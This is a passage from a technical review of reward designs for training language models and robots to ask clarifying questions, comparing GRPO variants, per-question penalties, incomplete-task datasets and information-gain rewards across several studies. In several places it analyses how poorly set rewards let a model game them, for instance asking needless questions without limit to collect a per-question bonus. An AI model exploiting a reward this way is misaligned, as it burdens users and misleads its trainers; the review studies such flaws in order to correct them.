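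Removing the division has had modest effects in experiments with other tasks. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Two Dr. GRPO runs reached 52.9% and 54.4% accuracy, compared with 52.6% for standard GRPO, so their average lead of about one point was smaller than the 1.5-point gap between them. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division helped when rewards were noisy and made little difference when they were sparse and reliable. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division, arguing that it adapts the size of each update to the question. The case for removing it is stronger when the reward covers asking for help, because the division can then reverse which action training favors.

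### One advantage for a whole dialogue

GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage. This causes little trouble when the output is a single request or a single answer, as in De Min and colleagues' experiments. In a longer dialogue, the model may ask one useful question and one pointless question before answering correctly, and training reinforces both. If it asks the right question but makes an arithmetic mistake afterwards, training discourages the question along with the mistake. Over many dialogues, training should favour useful questions, but comparisons within a small group are noisy, and *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* sampled only five dialogues per prompt.

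Output length also distorts the update. The original GRPO formula divides each output's contribution by its number of tokens. If a 20-token request and a 400-token answer have the same advantage, each token of the request gets 20 times as much weight. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* identifies this as a bias, and *What Broke & Why* notes that rambling can reduce a wrong answer's penalty per token. A failed dialogue full of needless questions likewise gets a smaller penalty per token than a short wrong answer. Dr. GRPO removes this bias by dividing by a constant instead of the output's length.

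Developers can also reward parts of the dialogue separately. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO that scores each reasoning step and credits each token only for steps that end at or after it. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* normalizes the rewards for individual questions separately from the reward for the whole dialogue. Every token still gets the advantage from the dialogue's outcome, but each question also gets its own advantage, so the model can learn that one question was more useful than another even when both led to the same answer.

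## Charging for questions when the conversation continues

A fixed reward for asking creates a new problem when the model can ask more than once. De Min and colleagues ended each training exchange after one output, so the model could earn this reward only once. If the conversation instead continues after the user replies, and every valid request earns 0.5, three requests earn 1.5, while a correct answer earns 1. Answering correctly after those three requests brings the total to 2.5. A fourth request before answering would raise the total to 3, so the best policy is to keep asking until something ends the conversation.

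Lowering the reward for each question doesn't stop the model from asking unnecessary ones. Even at 0.05 per question, asking one more before answering increases the total reward. Training for robots often discounts later rewards, for instance by 1% per step, but delaying a certain correct answer by one step then loses only 0.01, less than the question adds. Rewarding questions only when the final answer is right doesn't help either. At 0.5 per question, a correct answer after three questions earns 2.5, while an immediate one earns 1. Limiting the number of rewarded questions bounds the total, but the model still gains by reaching the limit on every task, including those it could finish alone.

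### Paying for the result and charging for questions

The alternative is to pay only for the final result and deduct a cost for each question:

R = Y − cN

This is Sowietzki and colleagues' return for advice, with Y now 1 for a right final answer, N the number of questions and c the price of each. Let p be the model's chance of being right without help and q its chance with help. Answering at once earns p on average, and asking one question first earns q − c. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

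q − c > p, or equivalently q − p > c

The threshold for a single decision depended only on p. Here the model also has to estimate q, because the value of help depends on how much it raises the chance of a correct answer. If a wrong answer loses points, help is worth more, and the condition becomes (q − p) × (r_correct − r_wrong) > c. With a penalty of −1 for mistakes, raising the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points adds 0.2 to the expected reward.

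In the earlier example, the model names a fully hidden object correctly 25% of the time by guessing and 98% of the time after a better view. With a penalty of 0.1 for asking, it earns 0.98 − 0.1 = 0.88 by asking and 0.25 by guessing, so it should ask. Suppose instead that the model faces a hard mathematics problem that it solves 30% of the time. The problem is fully stated, so the user can only reword it, which raises the chance to 31%. Asking then earns 0.31 − 0.1 = 0.21 and answering earns 0.30, so the model should answer even though it will probably be wrong. A fixed reward of 0.5 per request would favor asking in both cases.

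When the model can ask several questions, q has to include the benefit of the later ones. Suppose a user wants one of four cups, each equally likely, and the model can ask about only one cup at a time, as in "Is it the red one?" Guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and asking one question first raises this to 50%. If each question carries a penalty of 0.3, a model that looks only one question ahead would guess, because the gain of 0.25 is smaller than the penalty. But each "no" leaves fewer cups and makes the next question more valuable. If the model keeps asking until it knows which cup the user wants, it needs 2.25 questions on average, and its expected reward is 1 − 2.25 × 0.3 = 0.325, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Asking until it knows gives a higher expected reward than guessing immediately whenever the penalty per question is below 1/3.

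GRPO's division by the standard deviation can distort this penalty, just as it distorts a reward for asking. Suppose a group for the clear image contains four direct answers and four conversations in which the model asks one question first. A better view raises the chance of success from 95% to 98%, so all eight end correctly in about 75% of such groups. In those groups, each conversation with a question gets an advantage of −1, however small the penalty. With a penalty of 0.01, the rule slightly favors asking, but training would discourage it.

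### When success is too rare to learn from

If a model is rewarded only for the result, it must sometimes ask a question and then succeed before it can learn to ask. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help with Reinforcement Learning*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated household robot on instructions such as "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table" in homes with several cups. The robot had to find the cups, ask yes-or-no questions about color, place or size, and fetch the right one. When they gave a reward of 10 for success and deducted 0.01 per step, the trained robot asked no questions and completed none of the tasks.

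Their full reward adds payments along the way. At each step the robot gets

10 × success + 2.5 × subgoal + u × useful question − 0.05 × question over budget − 0.01

Each named term is 1 if the event happens at that step and 0 otherwise. Llama 3, a language model with access to the simulator's full description of the home, worked out the subgoals and the best sequences of questions in advance. If the task needs three questions, u is a third for each of the first three useful ones and zero afterwards. The total reward for questions in a task is therefore at most 1, a tenth of the reward for success, and repeating a question adds nothing. The budget is normally the smallest number of questions needed to identify the object the user wants.

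Ramrakhya and colleagues trained a small model with half a billion parameters this way and compared it with several alternatives. The table gives the success rates and, in the last two columns, the ratio of questions asked to questions needed. The unfamiliar tasks often required more questions than any task in training.

| Robot's policy | Success, new homes | Success, unfamiliar tasks | Questions, new homes | Questions, unfamiliar tasks |
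|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the full reward | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Same training, asking disabled | 33.7% | 22.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Supervised training on examples | 48.2% | 34.1% | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o with camera images | 25.2% | 19.8% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o with a text record of what it has seen | 61.8% | 49.2% | 3.2 | 2.2 |

These figures come from the April 2025 version of the paper, in which the trained model leads the best alternative by 28 and 16 percentage points. The abstract of a later version gives a smaller margin over all baselines, 10.4 to 16.5%. GPT-4o scored higher than the trained model, at 96.2% and 94.7%, when it received worked examples and a complete, error-free description of the home, which a real robot wouldn't have.

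The trained robot asked far more questions than it needed, and the small penalty for asking is a likely reason. A question over budget reduces the reward by 0.05, plus 0.01 for the extra step. Since success earns 10, an extra question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than 0.6 percentage points. The robot was trained using PPO without normalized advantages, so the penalty stayed small during training. Ramrakhya and colleagues also report an efficiency score, which reduces the credit for a success for each irrelevant question and for each relevant question above or below the required number. On unfamiliar tasks, the trained robot scored 32.4 and GPT-4o with the text record scored 32.2, so the robot's large lead in success nearly disappears when the score accounts for questions.

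### Free help that the developers withdraw

Help during training can also make success more common. In *EAPO* (2025; ICML 2026), Song, Ma and colleagues let a 7-billion-parameter model consult three copies of a 32-billion-parameter model while it practiced competition mathematics. The smaller model decided when to consult them and what to ask, and it could split a problem into parts and send each to a different copy. After training, it had to solve problems alone.

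Song and colleagues describe a penalty on consultation, but their reward formula scores only the final answer, giving 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format. To reduce the model's reliance on the experts, they leave out more of the experts' replies as training goes on. At training step s, they add a reply to the conversation with probability 1/s, so the model sees 10% of replies at step 10 and 1% at step 100. They also reduce the number of turns the model may use.

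This works without a penalty for asking because replies become less likely at each step. If a reply arrives with probability 1/s at step s, the expected gain from asking is (q − p)/s, where q and p are the chances of success with and without help. Help that would raise the chance of success by 50 percentage points is therefore worth 0.5 at the first step, 0.05 at the tenth and 0.005 at the hundredth, while each attempt still uses one of a shrinking number of turns. The model consulted the experts often at first and much less later.

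On three sets of competition problems, the model averaged 42.5% before training, 59.2% after reinforcement learning without experts, and 64.1% after training with them. The timing of the help mattered:

| Chance that a reply gets through at step s | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always 2% (the same total amount of help as 1/s) | 59.7% |
| 1/√s (slower withdrawal) | 62.8% |
| 1/s | 64.1% |
| 1/s² (faster withdrawal) | 59.8% |

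Withdrawing help too fast or spreading it thinly left almost no benefit over training without help. Two of the three sets have only 30 problems each, so the 1.3-point gap between the two best schedules is weak evidence about how fast to withdraw help. The gain from having experts at all is better supported, since another model, Qwen3-8B, improved by a similar 4.5 points over reinforcement learning alone.

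The experiments also include a real case of uncertainty that help can't resolve. When the experts were copies of the 7-billion-parameter model itself, training with them gave an average score of 58.9%, slightly below training without experts. Song and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, since the copies tend to make the same mistakes. The untrained model showed the same pattern, scoring 42.5% alone, 41.8% with copies of itself, and 49.4% with the larger experts. On those averages, consulting the larger experts is worth up to about 0.07 per problem, and consulting the copies is worth nothing, however unsure the model is.

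### Setting the price too low or too high

In the example with three images, a better view raises the chance of success by 3 percentage points on the clear image, 38 on the half-hidden one and 73 on the fully hidden one, so the model's best choices depend on the penalty for asking.

| Price of a question | Images the model should ask about | Questions per 100 images | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
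| Below 0.03 | All | 100 | 98% |
| 0.03 to 0.38 | Half hidden and fully hidden | 67 | 97% |
| 0.38 to 0.73 | Fully hidden | 33 | 84% |
| Above 0.73 | None | 0 | 60% |

If the penalty for asking is too low, the user answers 33 extra questions per 100 images to prevent one mistake. If it is too high, the model goes back to guessing, as it does when rewarded only for correct answers.

The right penalty for asking a question, c, depends on the user. It equals the burden of answering the question divided by the loss from a wrong answer. Suppose a wrong answer wastes ten minutes for each of two users. One can reply in a minute, so c should be 0.1. The other is in a meeting and loses five minutes to each interruption, so c should be 0.5. Asking about a half-hidden image avoids an expected loss of 3.8 minutes. After subtracting the time each user loses to the question, the first is 2.8 minutes better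 off and the second is 1.2 minutes worse off. The model learns to ask both users about such images if c is below 0.38 and neither if it is above, so no single value suits both.

Ramrakhya and colleagues make the same point about preferences for household robots. To address it, they trained separate policies, allowing each the minimum number of questions or one, two or four more before the penalty applied. Policies with larger allowances succeeded more often but also asked more questions relative to the number needed. An owner could choose among these policies, but each new preference would require another training run.

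The value of an answer also varies between users. *Ask or Answer* (2026) simulates conversations that correct false beliefs about health, with users who differ in how much they understand about health and how firmly they hold the belief. Its reward weighs the expected gain from a question against a penalty for the extra turn. The resulting policy used 30% fewer turns than one that always asked first, and scored higher once the reward included the turn penalty.

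A fixed penalty per question also doesn't reflect how much effort the question requires from the user. According to *Ask When It Pays*, a paper about robots that search for a particular object, earlier methods treated a brief clarification the same as a request for directions along the route. Robots could then raise their success rate by repeatedly asking for the more informative kind of help. If guiding the robot takes the user more effort than describing the object, asking for guidance should carry a larger penalty.

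### One model for many prices

Researchers were training systems to trade performance against help before the recent work on language models. *Ask4Help* (Singh, Weihs and colleagues, 2022) trained a separate policy to decide when a robot should call on an expert, without changing the robot's own parameters. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead put the penalties for each question and each word in the assistant's prompt, so the same model can serve a user who dislikes interruptions and one who dislikes long answers.

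One query in their data asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could mean the men's or the women's team. The assistant can guess, answer for both teams, or ask which one the user means. Its reward is

R = accuracy − α × number of clarification questions − β × number of words in the final answer

Accuracy measures the overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. In training, the penalty for each question, α, was 0, 2 or 20, and the penalty for each word, β, was 0.1, 0.7 or 5. A question is worthwhile if it raises expected accuracy by more than α. Answering for both teams is worthwhile if it raises accuracy by more than β times the number of extra words. Ten extra words reduce the reward by 1 point at the lowest β and by 50 at the highest. An assistant on a small screen or in a car would need a high β.

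Berant and colleagues trained the assistant by self-play, in which one copy of a language model, Gemma 2 9B, played the user and another the assistant. A round of training had four steps:

1. A program picked one meaning of the query and told only the simulated user.
2. The two copies held 192 conversations per query, each with a random pair of costs. The assistant could ask at most one question.
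3. For each pair of costs, the program averaged the rewards of the four possible courses of action: a single answer or several, with or without a question first. It chose the course with the highest average.
4. The assistant was the only copy that trained, on the best conversation that followed the chosen course for each meaning of the query.

They repeated this three times, each time with new conversations from the latest assistant. The averaging in the third step matters because a guess about the men's team gets full marks whenever the simulated user means the men's team. If the program kept the best conversations without averaging, it would teach the assistant that guessing carries no penalty. Averaged over both meanings, the guess gets only about half marks, because it is wrong whenever the user means the women's team.

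The table compares the trained assistant with two versions of the untrained model, one that always answered directly and one that always asked first. AmbigQA contains general-knowledge queries, and PACIFIC contains queries about financial documents that only the assistant can see. The figures are averages over all nine pairs of costs.

| Queries | Accuracy, always answers | Accuracy, always asks | Accuracy, trained | How often the trained model asks |
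|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, ambiguous | 14.3 | 16.3 | 19.9 | 40% |
| AmbigQA, clear | 35.6 | 31.9 | 41.3 | 26% |
| PACIFIC, ambiguous | 52.3 | 62.7 | 65.7 | 43% |
| PACIFIC, clear | 71.5 | 68.9 | 79.5 | 21% |

Asking a question about an ambiguous PACIFIC query added about 10 points on average to the untrained model's accuracy, which justifies a penalty of 2 but not of 20. On AmbigQA, asking added about 2 points, barely enough to offset the middle penalty. On clear queries, asking first lowered accuracy, so it would have been a mistake even with no penalty. The trained assistant was more accurate than both versions of the untrained model on all four kinds of query. Part of that gain comes from better wording, because the assistant also learned from the text of the selected questions and answers.

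The trained assistant asked less often as α rose. As β rose, it gave multiple answers less often and wrote shorter answers. The untrained model did not adjust sensibly to the same numbers in its prompt. When Berant and colleagues tried penalties that had not appeared in training, the trained assistant asked about as often as one would expect from the nearest penalties it had seen. A developer therefore wouldn't need to retrain it for every user.

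The assistant still asked too often on clear queries. It asked on 26% of clear AmbigQA queries and 21% of clear PACIFIC queries. Berant and colleagues estimated that these rates would be 20% and 16% if it always took the course of action that proved best on average for the query and the costs. The experiments also assume that someone supplies α and β. Berant and colleagues suggest inferring them from a user's preferences or feedback, but leave that for future work.

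## Rewarding a request only when the task needed one

A fixed penalty per question is the same whether or not the question was needed, so the model has to learn the difference from the results of many conversations. The assistant that Berant and colleagues trained still asked clarifying questions on more than a fifth of clear queries. Developers can give a more direct signal by removing a fact from a complete task and providing it only if the model asks. Because they know which tasks are incomplete, they can reward requests on those tasks and penalize them on the others.

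### Making a task incomplete

*Beyond Passive Critical Thinking* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces two sets of incomplete problems made from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. A language model marked the facts in each problem, the researchers deleted one fact at random, and the language model smoothed out the wording. In the paper's introductory example, a customer wants 16 glasses, and every second glass costs 60% of the normal price. If a glass normally costs $5, the total is $64. Without that price the problem has no answer, though a model may assume $10 and answer $128.

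Deleting a fact doesn't always make a problem unanswerable. To check, Wang and colleagues had a strong model, DeepSeek-V3, attempt each problem 16 times with a simulated user who knew the original. If more than 12 attempts gave an answer without asking, they assumed nothing essential was missing and discarded the problem. They also discarded it if none succeeded, or if more than 12 succeeded after one question, which meant the gap was too obvious. This left 1,368 problems, called GSM-MC. In a harder set of 1,134 problems, GSM-MCE, each problem also contains an irrelevant detail meant to mislead the model.

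Filtering also helps in training. When Wang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same number of unfiltered problems instead, its needless requests on complete problems rose from 7.7% to 12.5%, and its correct answers on GSM-MC fell from 60.8% to 55.2%. A likely reason is that some of the unfiltered "incomplete" problems were still answerable, so the reward encouraged the model to ask for information it didn't need.

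For *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu and colleagues used a simpler procedure. They deleted one sentence containing a number from each problem, used a language model to classify what remained as solvable or unsolvable, and kept the problems classified as unsolvable. They checked only a sample by hand.

### What each case earns

Both groups trained on a mix of complete and incomplete problems, which gives four cases. The table sets the base rewards in Qiu and colleagues' formula to 1.

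| Case | Qiu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fact missing, model asks | 0.3, plus 0.7 for a correct answer afterwards | 0.5, plus 1 for a correct answer afterwards |
| Fact missing, model answers | 0, then another try | 0 |
| Nothing missing, model asks | −2 | −0.5 |
| Nothing missing, model answers | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong | 1 if correct, 0 if wrong |

In Qiu and colleagues' scheme, the 0.3 reward for asking halves with each turn the model uses before it asks. A model that answers an incomplete problem is told that it is wrong and may try again, for up to four turns in all. If it asks on its second turn and then answers correctly, its total reward is 0.15 + 0.7 = 0.85, instead of the 1 it would have received for asking on its first.

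These rewards change what the model has to estimate. With a fixed reward for asking, the threshold depended on the model's chance of being right. Here it depends on m, the probability that a fact is missing. Suppose the model solves every problem once it has all the facts. Let G be what it gains by asking when a fact is missing, and L what it loses by asking when nothing is. Asking earns more on average when m × G > (1 − m) × L, or

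m > L / (G + L)

Reward schemes that look similar can set very different thresholds for asking. With Wang and colleagues' rewards, G is 1.5 and L is 0.5 if the model can still answer after a needless request, so it should ask whenever it estimates more than a 25% chance that something is missing. With Qiu and colleagues' rewards, L is 2 but G is only 0.15, because a model that answers too soon can still ask on the next turn. It should therefore ask only when it estimates that chance to be above 2/2.15, or 93%.

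Training also needs complete tasks, because if every task lacks a fact, m is always 1 and the penalty for a needless request never applies. The best policy is then to ask without reading the problem, just as it was when asking earned as much as a correct answer. Once every output in a GRPO group asks and then succeeds, the group provides no signal to change that policy.

Qiu and colleagues used equal numbers of complete and incomplete problems and call the balance critical. They also tried mixtures with 30% and 40% incomplete problems. The model recognized 87.3% of the gaps with the 30% mixture, 97.3% with 40% and 95.5% with 50%, while its success rate stayed between 60% and 65%. They didn't try training on incomplete problems alone, so the argument against doing so is based on the reward calculation.

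### Results on mathematics problems

Qiu and colleagues trained four small models using PPO instead of GRPO. The table shows the share of 865 incomplete GSM8K problems that each model solved within four turns. A model received the missing fact if it asked for it.

| Model | Untrained | Untrained, told that facts may be missing | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.8% | 21.0% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20.6% | 54.9% | 73.5% |
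| Qwen3-0.6B | 16.0% | 44.6% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.3% | 66.7% | 72.8% |

Comparing the last two columns gives a fairer measure of training, which adds between 6 and 41 percentage points. Telling an untrained model that facts may be missing achieves about a third of the most striking gain, from 1.8% to 61.6%, and between about two thirds and four fifths of the gain for the other three models.

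To measure needless requests, Qiu and colleagues tested two of the models on 3,814 problems, half of them complete and half incomplete. The trained 1.5-billion-parameter model asked for help on 86.1% of the incomplete problems, and 96.1% of its requests were needed. Those figures work out to needless requests on roughly 3.5% of the complete problems, compared with 2.2% before training. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from about 2.5% to 1.7%. Both models also improved on ordinary problems. Success rates on the standard GSM8K test rose from 52.0% to 69.7% for the smaller model and from 77.1% to 83.7% for the larger one.

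Qiu and colleagues suggest that the bonus for asking early makes the model give up too soon on problems that are merely hard. When they removed the halving, the model recognized fewer gaps (89.4% instead of 93.6%) but solved more problems (65.9% instead of 61.7%), and its responses were nearly twice as long.

Wang and colleagues used GRPO with eight outputs per group. The table shows some of their results for reinforcement learning alone. The Qwen models wrote out their reasoning before responding.

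| Model | Correct on GSM-MC, before and after | Needless requests on GSM8K, before and after | Correct on GSM8K, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2%, 62.1% | 0.0%, 5.5% | 87.8%, 87.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.9%, 85.5% | 0.1%, 5.0% | 94.6%, 92.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.2%, 58.0% | 0.1%, 8.0% | 64.1%, 79.2% |

Training made all three models ask for help needlessly, which they had rarely done before. Only the first response is scored on GSM8K, so a request for help counts as a failure. These failures are enough to account for the small drop in Qwen3-8B's accuracy. All three models asked needlessly more often than Qiu and colleagues' models did. The two thresholds predict a difference in this direction, but the models, prompts and test problems also differ.

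A model that asks for help doesn't always ask for the right fact. On GSM-MCE, where problems contain a misleading detail, the trained Qwen3-8B asked for something on 94.8% of problems but reached the correct answer on only 49.4%. The model gets the bonus of 0.5 whether or not its question is useful, so only the reward for the final answer encourages it to ask for the fact it needs.

Wang and colleagues say the bonus and penalty speed up training, because a model rewarded only for correct answers rarely earns a reward at first. Their evidence is a chart in which the reward starts higher and climbs faster with the bonus and penalty. But the plotted reward rises above 1, the maximum for a correct answer, so it includes the bonus. Some of the difference would therefore appear even if the model behaved the same way with and without them.

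### Several hidden gaps in one task

To build HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues had annotators take software and database tasks that leading models could already solve and add three to five gaps, called blockers, to each. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing values, 36% are requests with several valid readings, and 22% are contradictions. A contradictory database task might ask for patients who are both middle-aged and geriatric.

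Each blocker has an entry in a registry, with a description of the gap, the exact answer, and example questions. When the agent asks something, a separate language model compares the question with the registry and returns either the matching blocker's answer or "irrelevant question". One question can unlock at most one answer, and a broad question unlocks none, so an agent can't get everything by asking what else it should know. On question-and-blocker pairs labeled by people, the matching model had 97% precision and 91% recall.

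The agent also can't ask all its questions at the start, because it discovers many gaps only while working. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

Trinh and colleagues call their score for questions, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

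In a task with four gaps, an agent that asks about everything might need 20 questions to resolve all four, for a recall of 100%, a precision of 20% and an Ask-F1 of 33%. An agent that asks four questions and resolves three of the gaps scores 75% on all three measures. An ordinary average of precision and recall would have given the first agent 60%.

Ask-F1 makes a poor training reward, however. It is a single number at the end of a long task, it is zero until the agent finds at least one gap, and it doesn't show which questions helped. Trinh and colleagues therefore split it into two parts:

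- Each question that addresses a registered gap earns 0.3, and each irrelevant or repeated question loses 0.1.
- At the end, the agent earns the share of the gaps that it found, from 0 to 1.

The reward for each question encourages precision, and the final reward encourages recall. Neither depends on whether the agent completes the task.

With these values, the agent with 20 questions earns 4 × 0.3 − 16 × 0.1 + 1 = 0.6, the selective agent earns 3 × 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.55, and an agent that never asks earns 0. Ask-F1 ranks the two agents that ask in the same order, but the training reward makes less promising questions worthwhile. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 and a miss loses 0.1, so another question raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a gap. For the selective agent, another question would raise Ask-F1 on average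 only if that chance were above 37.5%. Trinh and colleagues chose the unequal values to encourage exploration. With a penalty of 0.33, the reward would have had the same 37.5% threshold.

*HiL Bench* describes training Qwen3 32B, an openly available model, in separate runs on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks. The trained models were then tested on 30 new tasks of each kind. The results below are from the paper's charts, which count a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

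| Test tasks | Ask-F1, untrained | Ask-F1, trained on the other kind | Ask-F1, trained on the same kind | Solved, untrained | Solved, trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 18% | about 30% | 46% | 11% | 24% |
| Software | 4% | about 12% | 21% | 1% | 7% |

The model solved more tasks even though its reward covered only its questions, but the gains amount to about four more of the 30 database test tasks and two more of the 30 software test tasks. On database tasks, the trained model's Ask-F1 is close to the 44.5% that the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro scored on the full set. GPT-5.5, a later addition to the leaderboard, has the highest combined Ask-F1 at 53% but solves only 29% of the tasks.

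Trinh and colleagues consider the transfer between database and software tasks their strongest evidence that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it can't resolve. The transfer is evidence that the model didn't just memorize a list of database questions, but there is a simpler explanation than a general skill. Both kinds of task use the same tool for asking, the same matching model and three to five gaps per task, so a model could carry over the habit of asking several narrow questions without getting much better at noticing when a question is needed.

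Complete tasks would help separate these explanations, but the training mix contained none. Trinh and colleagues measured needless questions only through precision. Although they had a complete version of every task, they report no test of whether the trained model asks questions on those versions.

### Training only on conversations that need a question

Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) went further in this direction in *SpeakRL*. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write about 25,000 conversations in which a user makes an ambiguous request to book a hotel, a train or something similar. They kept only conversations that succeeded through clarification, so the training mix contained none that the model could complete without asking a question.

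They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, using GRPO. An output earned 1 point for putting its reasoning and its question in the required format, and another if a language model judged the question relevant, clear and specific. An output without a question could earn at most partial credit for format and nothing for the second reward. They prompted the model to decide whether a question was necessary, but a good question always scored higher than no question.

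Training raised the share of simulated users who got everything they wanted from 25.6% to 46.2%, and shortened the average conversation from 8.1 turns to 5.8. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 44.1% with an average of 6.3 turns. The 2.1-point gap between the two models is about the size of the variation between runs. Claude Sonnet 4 also played the user and judged the questions during training, so the trained model was tested with the same model it had been trained with.

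Acikgoz and colleagues didn't measure needless questions, and they acknowledge that their reward doesn't penalize asking them. Shorter conversations are some evidence that the model doesn't ask endlessly. But a failed conversation can continue to the turn limit, so a higher success rate alone may shorten the average conversation.

The way the model's written reasoning changed during training is somewhat concerning. Early on, the model tended to conclude that it had all the information it needed. Later, it wrote that it should confirm the user's travel plans to avoid mix-ups. Acikgoz and colleagues interpret this as more careful thinking, and the early conclusion was wrong in their ambiguous conversations. But the reward would have encouraged the same change even if the conversations had been clear.

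### From artificial gaps to natural ones

All of these labels come from gaps made on purpose, and deleting a sentence can leave traces. One of Qiu and colleagues' problems asks for the total of the remainders when "the same integer" is divided by 3 and by 5, but the problem no longer mentions an earlier integer. An untrained model missed this, added up every possible remainder and answered 15. A trained model might learn to spot such loose references instead of checking whether it has enough information. Someone who forgets to mention a detail won't necessarily leave a similar clue. Wang and colleagues' rewording step should remove some of these traces, but their gaps still come from deleting one fact from a tidy problem.

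The tests on unfamiliar material don't show whether the skill carries over to requests that were incomplete from the start, because they also used questions with premises deliberately removed. Qiu and colleagues' models improved on general-knowledge and common-sense questions that the researchers had altered in this way. Wang and colleagues used MIP-MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems from which people had removed a premise by hand. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on it rose from 17.3% to 59.6%, though the percentages are consistent with a set of only 52 problems. These results do show that the skill carries over to new subjects, which is useful.

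HiL-Bench comes closer to real requests. Its annotators had to write gaps that could plausibly occur at work, and every task went through five or six rounds of review. But each gap also had to have a single correct answer that the agent couldn't guess. Reviewers rejected gaps with a common default, such as three retries or port 8080, because an experienced developer would fill them in without asking. Everyday requests are full of such gaps, and handling them well means knowing when not to ask. Whether a question is needed may also depend on the user, since one person wants to choose the hotel and another is happy with any in the area. Qiu and colleagues similarly observe that the missing information in an open-ended request is often a preference rather than a fact.

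Real users are also less reliable than the programs that hold the missing facts. When Qiu and colleagues mixed irrelevant chatter into the replies, their trained 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 47.2% of the problems, down from 61.6% with clean replies. Training still helped a lot, since the untrained model solved only 12.8% with the same chatter.

The share of incomplete tasks in real use may be very different from the 50% that Qiu and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues' trained Qwen3-8B asked a question on about 99% of incomplete problems and 5% of complete ones, which looks excellent in a test with equal numbers of both. But if only 50 of every 1,000 requests lacked something, a model with the same rates would ask about 50 necessary questions and 48 unnecessary ones.

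## Rewarding questions for the information they bring

A model trained on labels that mark tasks as incomplete learns when to ask, but not what to ask. Wang and colleagues, for example, gave the same bonus for useful and useless questions. Developers can instead score the question itself, either by measuring how much the reply helps the model toward the correct answer or by having another model check what it asked for. Under either method, "Can you tell me more?" should earn nothing unless it elicits useful information.

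### Measuring what a reply adds

Information gain is the rise in the log-probability of the correct answer once the model has the reply:

gain = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.25 before it asks and 0.75 after the user replies. The gain is log 0.75 − log 0.25 = log 3, or about 1.1 with natural logarithms. The gain is 0 if the reply leaves the probability at 0.25, and about −1.6 if a misleading reply lowers it to 0.05.

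Gains from successive replies add up. If one reply raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.5 and the next raises it to 0.75, the gains are log 2 and log 1.5, which sum to log 3. The model therefore can't earn more by splitting one useful question into several, and a repeated question adds nothing. The total can't exceed log 4 here because the probability can't rise above 1, whereas a fixed reward per request can add up without limit.

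The measure also favors better questions. In the earlier example, a user wants one of four cups. If the model asks "Is it the red one?", a "yes" raises the probability of the right cup from 1/4 to 1, a gain of 1.39, and a "no" raises it to 1/3, a gain of 0.29. A "no" is three times as likely, so the average gain is 0.56. If the cups all have different colors, the gain from "What color is it?" is always 1.39.

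A developer needs the correct answer to calculate this gain, but *CLAIM* (2026) describes a version that works without it. The model generates several answers, and a program groups those that mean the same thing. The gain is how much the user's reply reduces entropy, a measure of how widely the answers spread over the groups. *CLAIM* uses this gain to select the best clarification questions for training data. However, entropy measures certainty rather than correctness, so a reply that makes the model certain of the wrong cup scores as well as one that makes it certain of the right one.

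Information gain also differs from the value of help, which is the rise in the chance of a correct answer. A reply that raises this chance from 1% to 3% gains log 3, or about 1.10, although the model will still almost certainly fail. A reply that raises it from 50% to 98% gains only 0.67. On the clear image from the earlier example, a better view raises the chance from 95% to 98%, a gain of 0.03. Because this gain is still positive, information gain alone doesn't discourage needless questions. The developer has to add a penalty, such as a deduction for each question.

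### Adding a bonus for ambiguous queries

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng combine information gain with a bonus that depends on whether the query is ambiguous. Their method, CIGAsk, lets the model ask up to three questions before it answers and gives three kinds of reward:

- The final answer earns its F1 score, which measures its word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1.
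- Each question earns 0.3 times its information gain, after a program limits the gain to between −0.5 and 2. A reply that raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.75 therefore earns about 0.33.
- The whole dialogue earns the bonus or penalty in the table below.

| Query | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear | −0.3 | 0 |

The bonus is necessary because information gain can score only the questions the model asks. Li and colleagues call the bonus asymmetric because the model earns nothing extra for answering a clear query directly.

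Asking raises the bonus by 0.6 on an ambiguous query and lowers it by 0.3 on a clear one. If asking didn't affect the answer, the model should ask whenever the chance that the query is ambiguous is above 0.3 / (0.6 + 0.3), or one third. The threshold is lower when a reply improves the answer.

Because CIGAsk normalizes the gains separately from the rewards for the whole dialogue, it compares questions only with other questions. If two questions in a group have gains of 1.1 and 0.1, they get advantages of +1 and −1, even though both replies helped. Information gain therefore mostly teaches the model which question to ask, and the bonus teaches it when to ask.

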